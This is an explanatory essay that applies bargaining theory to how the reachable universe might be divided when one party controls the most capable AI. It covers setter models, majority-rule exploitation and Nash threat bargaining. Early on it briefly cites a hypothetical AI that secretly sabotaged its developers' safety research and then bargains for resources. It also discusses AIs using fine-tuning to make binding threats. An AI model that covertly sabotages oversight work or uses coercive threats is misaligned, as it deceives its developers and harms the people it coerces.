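# Disagreement points and take-it-or-leave-it offers in bargaining over the cosmic future

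## What is being divided, and what happens without a deal

In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is the payoff each party gets if talks fail. A take-it-or-leave-it offer is a single proposal that the other side can only accept or refuse. Economists developed both ideas to explain ordinary divisions, such as a wage or a school budget, and found that what happens if talks fail strongly affects the terms of a deal. Writers on the long-run effects of artificial intelligence now apply these ideas to dividing the stars and galaxies that people or machines might one day reach. They worry that one party might control the most capable AI, and so decide both what deal to offer the rest of the world and what happens if the others refuse.

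### The resources and the claimants

Nearly all the matter and energy to be divided lies outside Earth, in sunlight that no planet intercepts, in asteroids, in other stars and eventually in other galaxies. Hardly any of it is useful to anyone today. Advanced AI might change that, because systems that can do research and run factories without human labour could also build machines to collect the energy and spacecraft to reach it.

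Physics sets an upper bound on what can be divided. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated how far anything that leaves Earth now could ever get. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, even light that leaves today will never reach the most distant galaxies. The reachable region, which Ord calls the affectable universe, is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. It contains around 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those astronomers can observe. These figures rest on the standard cosmological model, and Ord warns that a model without accelerating expansion would need a new analysis.

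The stock is therefore enormous but finite, and once one party uses up a star, nobody else can use it. The stock also shrinks very slowly. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, put the loss at about one part in five billion each year, so a century of negotiation would lose roughly one part in fifty million. Since delay alone wastes almost nothing, if a failed deal wastes a lot, the loss has to come from something else, such as fighting, duplicated effort, or resources that nobody develops because nobody has a secure claim to them.

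States are the obvious claimants. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the United States and China as its example. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the work people do.) The two countries might agree on a fixed division of future resources while neither knows which will come out ahead. Companies, coalitions or individuals could in principle do the same. AI systems might also be parties. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes a bargain in which an AI that has secretly worked against its developers points out where its copies sabotaged safety research, and the developers promise it some resources to spend once AI far beyond human ability exists.

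The parties can also be groups with different moral outlooks. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), most of a future society holds fairly common-sense ethical views, and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority could fill the Milky Way with its idea of a good society while the minority took every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Forethought acknowledges that whether such groups reach a deal like this depends on how much power each holds and what would happen if they failed to agree.

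Bargaining over the cosmic future does not require formal talks. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, applies the word to any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, including diplomacy between national AI projects and negotiations over norms for settling space. Aydin Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, does not require explicit negotiation, only that one party's actions affect the other's payoff.

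### Why one party might face all the others

If several claimants had similar strength, the division of space would look much like ordinary diplomacy. The harder case is a lopsided one between the controller, meaning the person, company, state or AI system that controls the most capable AI, and everyone else. Mohseni points out that if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the stronger party is the people who control it.

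The extreme version of this position is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on everyone else. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". The most obvious route is military superiority, but Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines an economic one. Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes. After AGI, however, growth might become superexponential, with the growth rate itself rising as an economy expands. A country that entered this phase first would grow faster than the others and widen its lead. If the phase lasted long enough, that country could produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. The analysis leaves out the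 possibility that other countries would intervene by force, and Forethought concludes that the leader could outgrow the world only if it tried hard to.

Nobody currently owns the resources of the solar system, and *How to make the future better* warns that a country or company could also grab these to turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority, with something like a billion times more energy at stake. One objection, in the comments on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, is that constant radiation and the difficulty of sending power and data over planetary distances hardly favour permanent dominance by a single actor. The comments also include a guess that a leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage before going to space, because there is so much room for growth on Earth.

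These arguments concern what could happen, and the economic one holds only if the leader wants to dominate. But a single controller would change the problem considerably. Trade between moral outlooks, for instance, requires people with different outlooks who each have something to trade, and Forethought lists the concentration of power among the possible obstacles to it.

### A bargain over 100 units

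Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, defines a two-party bargaining problem as a set F of feasible agreements, each a pair of payoffs, together with a disagreement point d = (d₁, d₂). The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the parties get if they cannot agree.

Suppose the reachable resources come to 100 units. One party is the controller, and the other is everyone else acting together ("the others" from here on). Without a deal, the controller gets 60 units, the others get 20, and 20 are wasted. A party's payoff equals the number of units it gets, except where the example changes. The feasible agreements are all pairs (x, y) of nonnegative numbers with x + y ≤ 100.

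The default is what happens if the parties reach no deal. The disagreement point is the payoff each party gets under the default, here (60, 20). Economists also call it the threat point, since each side may try to move it by threatening the other. The surplus is what a deal produces beyond the sum of the parties' default payoffs, here 100 − (60 + 20) = 20. Neither side has a reason to accept less than its default payoff, so the deals that waste nothing and that both could accept range from 60 for the controller and 40 for the others to 80 for the controller and 20 for the others.

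| Outcome | Controller | The others | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Deal, the others take the whole surplus | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Deal, equal split of the surplus | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Deal, the controller takes the whole surplus | 80 | 20 | 0 |

For Mohseni, the default is whatever would follow if the parties stopped cooperating, which need not be war. Sometimes the parties partly choose the default. In the model that DiGiovanni proposes, two AI agents make demands on a contested resource, and each also has a policy for what it will do if the demands clash, say because one insists on 50% and the other on 70%. The policy might be to leave the resource alone or to start a conflict. A controller may have much more choice over the default than anybody else.

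The 60 and 20 are made up, and they are favorable to the weaker side. In Forethought's illustration for the United States and China, each country has 10 units today. Without an agreement, the one that wins a decisive strategic advantage ends up with 10,000 units and the other with 1.

The rules of the talks matter as well as the payoffs. The party with the sole right to make the proposal is called the agenda setter, or "the setter". A controller that is also the setter can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if the others refuse, they get the default payoff of 20. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modelled a proposer of this kind. The mathematician John Nash studied parties who can both bargain. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs.

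Talks can also go on for years. A party's outside option is what it gets by leaving them for good, which may differ from what it gets while they continue. (DiGiovanni uses the term more broadly, for whatever each side does once their demands prove incompatible.) A controller that keeps building during the talks might do very well out of a stalemate, regardless of what it would get by walking out.

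### Who takes the surplus, and who already holds most of the total

Discussions of this kind of bargaining often conflate who takes the surplus with who already holds most of the resources under the default. In the example, the deal creates a surplus of 20 units out of 100. Even if the others take all of it, the controller still has 60 units to their 40.

If each side would instead get 40 units without a deal, with 20 wasted as before, the surplus would still be 20, and splitting it equally would leave each side with 50. The others would get 20 units more than under the equal split in the table, a gain as large as the whole surplus, even though the rules of the talks and everyone's negotiating skill stayed the same. An even division of the gains from a deal can therefore leave the total divided very unevenly, and someone who objects to the uneven total may have no objection to the negotiation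 itself.

Baumann mentions that theorists usually normalise payoffs so that the disagreement point is zero. Here, that means subtracting 60 from the controller's payoff and 20 from the others', which leaves two parties who start with nothing and have 20 units to share. The problem now looks perfectly symmetrical. Normalising is harmless for working out how the gains divide, but it makes it easy to miss the 80 units already allocated by default.

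Mohseni judges a party's default by comparing it with the no-interaction baseline, which is what the party would have if the other side did not exist. This baseline can be better than the default. In his model, the human default is (1 − δ) times the payoff people had before AI, where δ is the fraction they lose if bargaining fails. An AI that outbids people for land, energy and materials would reduce what they keep even without violence.

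Suppose the others would have had 35 units if the controller had never existed. Their default of 20 then corresponds to a δ of 15/35, or about 0.43. An equal split of the surplus brings them up to 30. Both sides prefer this deal to no deal, and nothing is wasted, but the others are 5 units worse off than if the controller had never existed. Mohseni does not claim that the baseline is the right moral standard, and he allows that a standard of fair division would judge some outcomes differently. He argues that bargaining guarantees a party only its disagreement payoff, and that nothing in the theory ties that payoff to what the party had before.

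The others can move the default in their favour if they have leverage, the ability to make the controller worse off if there is no deal, either by withholding something it needs or by imposing a loss on it. If, in the example, the others supplied computer chips without which the controller could secure only 40 units instead of 60, the disagreement point would be (40, 20) and the surplus would be 40. An equal split of the surplus would then give the controller 60 and the others 40, instead of 70 and 30, even though the others' own default has not improved.

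How much these numbers matter to the parties depends on what they want. Some wants are satiable, meaning that a small share of resources nearly meets them. Someone who hopes for a long and comfortable life among friends could have it within one solar system, and extra galaxies would add next to nothing. With linear wants, each additional unit is worth as much as the last. A person who wants to own galaxies as collector's items, an example from Forethought, may care as much about the billionth as about the first. Setting payoffs equal to units assumes that both sides have linear wants, so each unit the controller gives away lowers its own payoff by as much as it raises the other side's.

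Writers take four views of what to expect or do in the lopsided case. The most pessimistic is that parties without leverage keep only their no-deal outcome, here 20 units. Another is that the powerful will share anyway, because they give up little by doing so. A third is that the parties should agree on the split before anyone wins, while each still has reason to fear losing. The last is that threats should not count, and that a rule should set the default so that the stronger party cannot choose it.

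## How a take-it-or-leave-it proposer profits from a bad default

In the 100-unit example, a controller that could make one final offer would leave the others with the 20 units they would have had anyway and keep 80. The reasoning comes from a 1978 model of local budget votes, which also implies, less obviously, that the proposer does better when the default is worse for the voters.

### One proposer and one vote

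Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled a town that holds a referendum on how much to spend on a public service such as schools. Each voter has an ideal budget, which balances better schools against higher taxes, and likes a budget less the further it is from that ideal in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If two candidates competed for votes by promising budgets, both would promise the median voter's ideal budget, because it beats any other in a head-to-head vote.

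Romer and Rosenthal removed competition between proposers. In their model, one body, perhaps a school board, has the sole right to propose a budget, so voters cannot hold out for the one the median voter prefers. This body, the setter, wants the largest budget that will pass. A superintendent might want this out of a sincere belief in education or because they enjoy running a large agency. The setter knows every voter's preferences, everybody votes, and the vote is held only once. If the proposal fails, the town gets the default, which Romer and Rosenthal call the status quo or fall-back position and which might be zero spending or last year's budget.

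Each voter therefore compares just two budgets, the proposal and the default, and votes yes if the proposal is at least as good. The setter looks for the largest budget that gets a majority.

By Romer and Rosenthal's Proposition 2, if two possible defaults are both below the median voter's ideal, the budget that passes under the lower default is at least as large as the one that passes under the higher default.

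The proof assumes only that each voter's preferences have a single peak. It compares three budgets: the lower default, the higher default, and a proposal larger than both. Because of the single peak, the middle budget can never be a voter's worst of the three. So if a voter prefers the proposal to the higher default, the lower default must be the worst, and the voter also prefers the proposal to that. Everyone who would vote for the proposal against the higher default would still vote for it against the lower one, so the setter can still pass whatever it could pass before, and perhaps something larger.

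Suppose every voter dislikes spending 10 too much exactly as much as spending 10 too little. A voter then accepts a proposal if their ideal is at least halfway from the default to the proposal. If the median voter wants to spend 50, a majority will accept anything up to 100 minus the default.

| Default | Budget after the vote | Setter's gain over the default | Median voter's distance from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
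| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 30 | 70 | 40 | 20 |
| 45 | 55 | 10 | 5 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 10 |

With a default of 0, the median voter approves a budget of 100 and ends up as dissatisfied as if the town had no schools. Once the default reaches 50, no larger budget can win a majority, and the setter has no reason to propose a smaller one, so it stays with the default. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) gives the same result in general form. If the default is 0 and a voter's loss grows with the square of the distance from the ideal, the voter gains from any policy between 0 and twice the ideal.

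The setter need not want unlimited spending. If the board's ideal were 80, it would propose 80 when the default is 0, even though it could pass 100. With a default of 30, it would still propose 70.

Oddly, voters can gain by giving up some control. If the law let the board spend 45 without asking anyone, the budget would be 55 instead of 100, because rejecting the board's proposal would no longer leave voters without schools. Romer and Rosenthal also describe a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, even though the best replacement by ordinary cost-benefit analysis is the same however bad the old bridge is. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a design so expensive that every one of them would have preferred a cheaper one.

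### From budgets to shares

Dividing resources is simpler because the others always want more, rather than preferring some middle amount. They will accept any offer at least as good as their default, so in the 100-unit example the controller offers 20 and keeps 80, or offers slightly more if indifferent people might refuse. As with a school budget already at 50, the controller gains nothing by proposing a deal when the default wastes nothing, for example if it would get 80 units without a deal and the others would get 20.

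The controller gets 100 minus the others' default, whatever its own default is, as long as a deal would produce some surplus. Suppose the controller can cut the others' default from 20 to 5, but doing so lowers its own from 60 to 55. The waste under the default doubles from 20 units to 40, but the controller can now offer 5 and keep 95, which is 15 more than before.

The same formula implies that leverage over the proposer does not improve the offer. Under an equal split, supplying the controller's computer chips raised the others' share from 30 units to 40. Under a take-it-or-leave-it offer, supplying the chips does not raise their share, because their own default is still 20. To benefit from the chips, the others would need some way to make or commit to a demand of their own, which the model rules out. Similarly, Mohseni finds that if an AI has strong bargaining power, humans fall below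 their no-interaction baseline even when the AI depends on them completely.

### When the proposer also picks the default

Romer and Rosenthal assume that the law generally specifies the default and that the setter cannot change it. Oregon, for instance, tied the default to what each school district had spent in 1916.

Romer and Rosenthal noticed that a setter would like to choose the default if it could. At the time, the US Congress was considering bills that would make federal programs justify their budgets from zero every five years. The aim was to cut waste, but they argued that for programs most legislators wanted to keep, the threat of a zero budget would give the agencies more power, and that a default above zero would control spending better. They suggested that an agency that controls its own proposals may well prefer a low default.

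The controller of the most capable AI might also be able to choose the default. An ordinary setter takes whatever surplus the default leaves, but this controller could increase that surplus by making the no-deal outcome worse for the others, and then take the increase as well. If it could push both defaults to zero, it could keep all 100 units.

How easily it could do this depends on timing. A controller might act before making its offer, for instance by claiming so many asteroids that the others really would have only 5 units without a deal. Their beliefs about the controller's intentions then don't matter, because it has already worsened their default.

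The controller might instead only threaten to do the damage if the others refuse its offer. Suppose that after a refusal it can either take 60 units and leave the others 20, or punish them, which leaves it 55 and them 5. Punishing them leaves the controller 5 units worse off and gains it nothing, because the talks are over. If the others expect it to take the 60, they will treat their default as 20 and turn down anything less, so the controller can keep only 80. The threat works only if the others believe the controller would accept this loss to carry it out. If punishing them left the controller with 70 instead of 55, they would have good reason to believe the threat, but then the real default would be 70 for the controller and 5 for the others.

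AI might make threats more believable even when carrying them out would hurt the side making them. DiGiovanni suggests that advanced AIs could make commitments that humans can't. For example, fine-tuning (further training) could change how an AI will act, and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, could let others verify the change. In DiGiovanni's model, a side could commit, for instance, to demand everything if it can prove the other side would give in, and otherwise to accept no less than half and fight if the two sides disagree.

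There are two problems with using this model to predict what a controller could get. It assumes all commitments are fully credible, but DiGiovanni expects some real ones won't be. It also lets the weaker side make commitments. Unlike Romer and Rosenthal's voters, that side could commit never to accept less than half, or cut off the channel through which it would learn of the controller's threats, so that threats achieve nothing.

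The controller can worsen the default at no risk to itself only if the others never refuse. In the original model they never do, because the controller knows exactly what they will accept. Suppose instead that they refuse an offer of 20 about 5% of the time, perhaps by mistake. The controller then gets 79 units on average. With the harsher default it gets 95 if they accept and 55 if they refuse, which is better on average unless they refuse more than 40% of the time. If both defaults are zero, it does better unless they refuse more than 21% of the time. People do refuse offers they consider unfair, but they would have to do so fairly often for the harsh default to be a mistake. When both sides can bargain, as in Nash's theory of threats, the controller's own default matters again, and hurting itself to hurt the others is a more serious trade-off.

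### Whose consent the proposer needs

So far the setter has faced a single party that can refuse its offer. Under majority rule, the setter needs only enough votes to win, and it will buy the cheapest ones. In an example from *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (Diermeier and Fong 2010), a setter and two voters, B and C, divide 10 dollars. The default gives the setter 3, B 3 and C 4. All three vote, so the setter needs one vote besides its own. B's vote costs 3 dollars and C's costs 4, so the setter gives B 3, gives C nothing and keeps 7. C loses the 4 dollars it would have had under the default and can't block the proposal. If everyone had to agree, the setter could gain nothing, because the default already divides all 10 dollars.

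The same thing can happen in the 100-unit example. Suppose the others are five blocs whose defaults are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 units, and the controller needs three of their five votes. It gives the three blocs with the lowest defaults 9 units and keeps 91, whereas it would keep 80 if all five had to agree. The blocs with defaults of 5 and 6 units get nothing, because their better defaults mean the controller would have to offer them more for their votes.

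A party can count on its default only if the deal needs its consent. A proposer who wins over a majority with its offers also needs an institution whose votes bind the losers, such as a legislature or a world body with real authority. Without one, a bloc that dislikes the deal can still keep whatever it can hold, though that may be less once its neighbours have joined the controller.

Majority rule can also make the deal itself wasteful. When only one other party has to agree, the setter has no reason to propose waste, since it would come out of the setter's own surplus. In another of Diermeier and Fong's examples, three players share equally the cost of producing some benefits. The setter has to compensate only one of the two voters for their share of the cost, so it ignores the other's share and produces more than is worthwhile.

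### Several votes with a known last one

A single final offer is an odd assumption for talks that might last for decades. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, also considered how a setter could exploit a sequence of elections. Rosenthal (1990), in *The Setter Model*, wrote that the original model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics, and noted that predictions depend on whether voters look ahead or consider only the current vote.

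*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) assumes that voters do look ahead. In each of a fixed number of rounds, the setter proposes something, the voters choose between it and the current default, and the winner becomes the default for the next round. Whatever wins the last round takes effect. The setter can't commit to future proposals, so in each round it proposes whatever is best for it at that point.

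They find that, with enough rounds, the setter gets its favourite outcome from any initial default if the problem is "manipulable". A problem is manipulable if, for every outcome except the setter's favourite, there is some alternative that both the setter and a majority of voters strictly prefer. If this condition fails, there are some initial defaults from which the setter never gets its favourite.

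One of their examples has four policies, w, x, y and z, and a default of z.

| | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Setter | w, x, y, z |
| Voter 1 | z, w, x, y |
| Voter 2 | x, y, z, w |
| Voter 3 | y, z, w, x |

All three voters prefer the default z to the setter's favourite, w, but with three rounds the setter still gets w. The reasoning works backwards from the last round, when the setter proposes its favourite among the policies that can beat the current default. In that round, a default of x would become w, y would become x, and z would become y. With two rounds left, by the same reasoning, a default of z would end up as x and a default of y as w. In the first round the setter proposes y. If the voters accept, they will end up with w, and if they refuse, they will end up with x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so y passes. Voter 1 would like to keep z, but voters 2 and 3 would vote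 it away later.

Dividing resources always meets the condition if no voter has a veto. As long as some voter has something, the setter can take part of it, keep some, and divide the rest among all the other voters, who then vote yes. Under simple majority rule, three rounds are enough for the setter to get everything. In the example with five blocs, the controller keeps 91 units with one round, 98 with two and all 100 with three. After one round, only the blocs with 2, 3 and 4 units would have anything, so in a second round the controller needs to give units only to the bloc with 2. Four of the five blocs then have nothing to lose, so in a third round it doesn't need to give anyone anything. This assumes that blocs vote yes when they are indifferent, as Romer and Rosenthal's voters do. The general result relies on a weaker assumption, mainly that each voter always breaks the same tie in the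 same way. Stricter voting rules only slow the setter down. If nine of ten voters had to agree, ten rounds would be enough.

Extra rounds don't help the setter in the original budget model. If the median voter wants 50 and the default is 30, the setter passes a budget of 70 and then can't raise it, because a majority prefers 70 to anything larger. The setter could pass a larger budget by combining it with payments to voters, since Ali, Bernheim and colleagues show that such payments make any decision manipulable unless some voter has a veto.

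The others in the 100-unit example have a veto if they act together. Once they have 20 units and the controller has 80, the controller can't gain more without making them worse off, however many rounds there are. If they instead split into five blocs that vote by majority, they could lose everything. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues leave open how well voters could protect themselves by forming blocs.

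### Open-ended talks

Diermeier and Fong reach nearly the opposite conclusion about repeated proposals. Their model has no fixed last round. After each vote, the setter has a high chance of being able to propose again, and the last proposal that passed is the new default.

In the 10-dollar example, the default gives 3 dollars to the setter, 3 to B and 4 to C. In a single vote, the setter gives B 3 dollars and keeps 7. If the setter can come back with another proposal, B will refuse this deal. Once C has nothing, the setter could propose to keep all 10 dollars, and C would not object, so B would end up with nothing too. B therefore refuses any deal that leaves C with less than 3, even though B doesn't care about C. The setter ends up with 4 dollars, and B and C get 3 each. The setter would like to promise not to come back, but in this model nobody would believe the promise.

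Now suppose everyone knows that there will be exactly two votes. If C refuses the first proposal, the default stays where it is, and in the last vote the setter will buy B's vote, which is cheaper, and leave C with nothing. C gets nothing either way and has no reason to resist, so the setter passes the first proposal with C's vote and then takes all 10 dollars in the second round. In open-ended talks, C does have a reason to resist, because C can expect 3 dollars by refusing.

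The two models therefore give different results because of the deadline. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues point out that a known last round gives the setter a little commitment power, because the talks must end in a take-it-or-leave-it offer. They prove that the setter does at least as well with several rounds as with one, and at least as well with one round as with no limit. A setter therefore has a reason to create a deadline. For this to work when the parties are dividing resources by majority vote, they need only learn of the deadline three rounds before the end. A controller that decides when its spacecraft launch might be able to set such a deadline easily.

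The protection that voters have in Diermeier and Fong's model may also be fragile. They assume that dollars are indivisible and call this assumption critical to their main results. They also mention equilibria in which a setter that randomises its proposals eventually gets everything, though they argue that these disappear if the legislature must first vote on whether to discuss a proposal.

### When the proposer doesn't know what the others will accept

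These models also assume that the setter knows the voters' preferences. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner 2022) studies a setter that can keep making proposals to a single voter with a veto, without knowing the voter's ideal point. If the setter can't commit to not improving a rejected offer, the voter has a reason to keep refusing, and in some equilibria the setter concedes so quickly that it loses most of its power.

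In other equilibria the setter keeps that power by making a low offer first. Suppose the default is 0, the setter wants 100, and the voter's ideal is either 40 or 70. If the setter starts at 100 and then comes down to 80, a voter who wants 70 will wait for the 80. If it first proposes slightly less than 40, a voter who wants 40 accepts at once, but a voter who wants 70 refuses, because 100 is slightly closer to 70 than the offer is. After a refusal, the setter knows that the voter wants 70 and can hold out for 100. If the setter's payoff rises linearly with the budget, this beats proposing 80 to both kinds of voter when the chance that the voter wants 70 is above two thirds. In *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024), however, being able to revise an offer can hurt a setter that can't take the whole surplus, if everyone is already fairly sure that conditions favour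 a large proposal.

The low first offer works only because voters have an ideal point in the middle. A buyer always prefers a lower price, and someone dividing up galaxies may always prefer more of them. In standard bargaining theory, a patient seller who can't commit to a price ends up charging everyone roughly what the least eager buyer would pay.

In the 100-unit example, suppose the others' default is worth either 20 or 30 units, with a three-quarters chance that it is 20, and only they know which. If the controller can make only one offer, it does best by offering 20, which gets it 75 units on average. But if it can make another offer after a refusal, it would rather offer 30 and keep 70 units than settle for its default of 60. Knowing this, the others will refuse 20 even when their default is worth only 20, so a patient controller ends up offering about 30 either way. Patience may be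 common in this setting because delay wastes so little of the reachable universe, although the parties might be impatient for other reasons.

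## How the default sets the split when both sides can bargain

A setter can ignore its own default because the others can only accept or refuse its offer. If the others can also make demands, neither side can claim the whole surplus just by asking for it, and the split depends on what both would get without a deal. John Nash developed the standard theory of this kind of bargaining. In 1950 he worked out how two parties would share the gains over a given default, and in 1953 he let them compete over the default.

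### The product of the gains

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people should each expect from a chance to cooperate. He assumed that both are highly rational, bargain equally well and know each other's preferences exactly. His answer is the feasible agreement (x, y) that maximises

(x − d₁)(y − d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the disagreement payoffs and neither party gets less than its own.

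In the 100-unit example, the product of the two sides' gains over the default is (x − 60)(y − 20), where the controller gets x units, the others get y, and x + y = 100. If the controller gets 80 units and the others get 20, the others gain nothing and the product is 0. At 75 and 25, the product is 15 × 5 = 75. It peaks at 70 and 30, where both sides gain 10 and the product is 100. Because a unit is worth the same to whoever holds it, an equal split of the surplus always gives the largest product.

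The product may look arbitrary, but Nash derived it from four conditions on how rational people would settle:

- They never choose a deal if another feasible deal is better for both.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, they gain equally. For Nash, this expressed their equal bargaining skill.
- The scale used to measure a party's payoff makes no difference. Doubling every number for one side, including its default, leaves the deal unchanged.
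- If they would choose some deal from a long list, they would also choose it from any shorter list that still includes it.

The 100-unit example needs only the first two. Any pair of gains that totals 20 or less is feasible, so the situation looks the same from both sides and they gain equally. Since they waste nothing, each gains 10.

Nash used the other two conditions for lopsided problems. He rescaled the payoffs so that the deal with the largest product of gains gave each side a gain of 1. No feasible deal can then have gains totaling more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of it and a large chance of the (1, 1) deal would have a product above 1. The feasible deals therefore fit inside a symmetrical set of deals whose gains total at most 2. The parties would choose (1, 1) from that larger set, and removing the unavailable deals doesn't change their choice.

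Gains need not be equal when the parties can't transfer value freely. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack swap belongings without money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utility scales Nash assigned them, Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5. If they could also pay each other, and a point on either scale were worth the same amount of money, they could raise the total gain from 17 to 18, and each would gain 9.

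Resources in space are more like money than like Bill's bat, since the parties could divide them in any proportion. But equal gains also require each side to value every unit equally. Suppose both defaults are zero and the others' payoff is the square root of the number of units they get, so that they like 25 units for certain as much as an even chance of all 100. The product of the two sides' gains, (100 − y)√y, is largest when y is about 33, so the others get a third instead of half. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020) also finds that the more risk-averse side gets less, using a model in which both sides choose how tough to be and more toughness raises the chance that the talks break down. If the controller is the side with satiable wants, this effect favours the others.

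Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that another reasonable set of four conditions, different from Nash's, also singles out one solution. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. In the square-root example, the others get about 38 units, compared with 33 under Nash's solution. In the basic example, both solutions give 70 and 30.

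Some evidence suggests that people find the product a sensible way to compromise. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) asked people to choose among health proposals affecting three groups. One proposal might save each group $51 on a medical visit, while another saves one group $1 and the other two $101 each. Adding up the savings favours the unequal proposal, and multiplying them favours the equal one. When the two methods disagreed, participants strongly preferred the product. However, all the groups had the same disagreement point, so the experiment doesn't test whether people would accept 70 and 30 as a compromise when one side's disagreement point is 40 units higher.

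### Choosing the threat before the talks

Nash's 1950 theory assumes that neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent, so it leaves out threats. That assumption doesn't hold for a controller that could claim every asteroid while the others are still talking. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to cases in which threats can play a role. Kohlberg and Neyman's *Cooperative Strategic Games* (2017) describes the procedure in two stages. First, each side declares what it will do if negotiations fail, and the outcome of carrying out both threats becomes the disagreement point. The two sides then cooperate fully and share the gains over that point.

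Suppose, as before, that the controller could punish the others after a failed deal, losing 5 units itself and taking 15 from them. If it commits to doing this, the disagreement point moves from (60, 20) to (55, 5). The surplus grows from 20 units to 40, each side gets half of it on top of its default, and the split becomes 75 and 25. The controller gets 5 units more than it would without the threat. If the talks sometimes failed anyway, the threat would still benefit the controller on average unless they failed more than half the time.

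A little algebra shows which threats pay. Each side gets its default plus half the surplus, so the controller's share is

x = d₁ + ½(100 − d₁ − d₂) = 50 + ½(d₁ − d₂).

The others get 50 − ½(d₁ − d₂). Only the gap between the two defaults affects the split, so each side wants its own default to be as far above the other's as possible. A threat that would lower the controller's default by c units and the others' by h units changes the controller's share by ½(h − c), so the threat helps the controller whenever h is greater than c.

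Kohlberg and Neyman credit the mathematician Lloyd Shapley with this way of writing the solution. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, found it independently. They also point out that several rival theories of bargaining with threats, including one built on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, give the same result when the parties can transfer payoffs one for one. Nash's conditions and these alternatives therefore give the same split in the 100-unit example.

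In one of Kalai and Kalai's examples, a player can do nothing, which leaves both players with $0, or sacrifice $1 so that the other gets $3. The players can't threaten each other effectively, because the first can keep their payoffs equal by doing nothing and the second has no choices to make. They split the available $2 equally, so the first player makes the sacrifice and the second pays them $2.

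The result can be very unequal even when the parties share the surplus equally. With defaults of 95 and 2, the gap is 93, and the formula gives the controller 96.5 units and the others 3.5. Each side gains 1.5 units. Even if the others won the whole surplus, they would have only 5 units.

### Threats from both sides

The others can make threats too. Suppose again that if they withheld their chips, the controller would lose 20 units and they would lose nothing. Each cell below shows the defaults, then the resulting split, with the controller's number first.

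| | The others keep supplying chips | The others withhold chips |
|---|---|---|
| Controller doesn't punish | Defaults 60, 20; split 70, 30 | Defaults 40, 20; split 60, 40 |
| Controller punishes | Defaults 55, 5; split 75, 25 | Defaults 35, 5; split 65, 35 |

Threatening punishment gets the controller 5 more units, and threatening to withhold the chips gets the others 10 more, whatever the opposing side threatens. So both threaten, and they settle on 65 and 35. The deal wastes nothing, but if it fell through, they would waste 60 of the 100 units. The two sides have no reason to agree to drop both threats. The shares always add up to 100, so the controller would gain 5 units and the others would lose 5.

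Threatening to withhold the chips would be worthwhile for the others even if carrying out the threat would hurt them. If they would lose 8 units by withholding the chips, the gap between the defaults would still shrink by 12, and they would gain 6 units from the threat.

Comparing what each party can guarantee for itself isn't enough to tell who has the stronger threat. Kohlberg and Neyman give this game, in which player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses a column, and player 1's payoff comes first:

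| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| Bottom | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

Each player can guarantee an average payoff of 0, and the best outcomes total 3. But if player 1 chooses the top row, player 1 finishes exactly one point ahead whichever column player 2 picks. Nash's solution therefore gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 1.

With more than two parties, someone who can spoil the outcome for everyone has a particularly strong position. In another of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, one player can either let everyone have a payoff of 1 or reduce everyone to 0. Against a single opponent, the threat gains the player nothing because it hurts both equally. With three opponents, the spoiler ends up with 1.5 and the others with about 0.83 each. As the number of players grows, the spoiler's share approaches about a quarter of the total. Kohlberg and Neyman use the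 example to describe officials who can block a project and extract bribes, but a small country with the only factory for some essential component might be in a similar position.

This threat is weaker if carrying it out also hurts the spoiler. If blocking approval exposed an official to punishment worth half of the lost output, the official's position would be worth a quarter of what it was before. Kohlberg and Neyman suggest that calculations like this could help in designing laws that discourage such threats.

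### Committing to a threat

This assumes that a party will carry out its threat if the talks fail. Kalai and Kalai quote a distinction that the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten drew in 1972. Threats are variable if each party can commit to one of several ways to retaliate, and fixed if the situation determines what happens without an agreement. A controller that can't commit to punishing the others has a fixed default of 60 and gets 70 units rather than 75.

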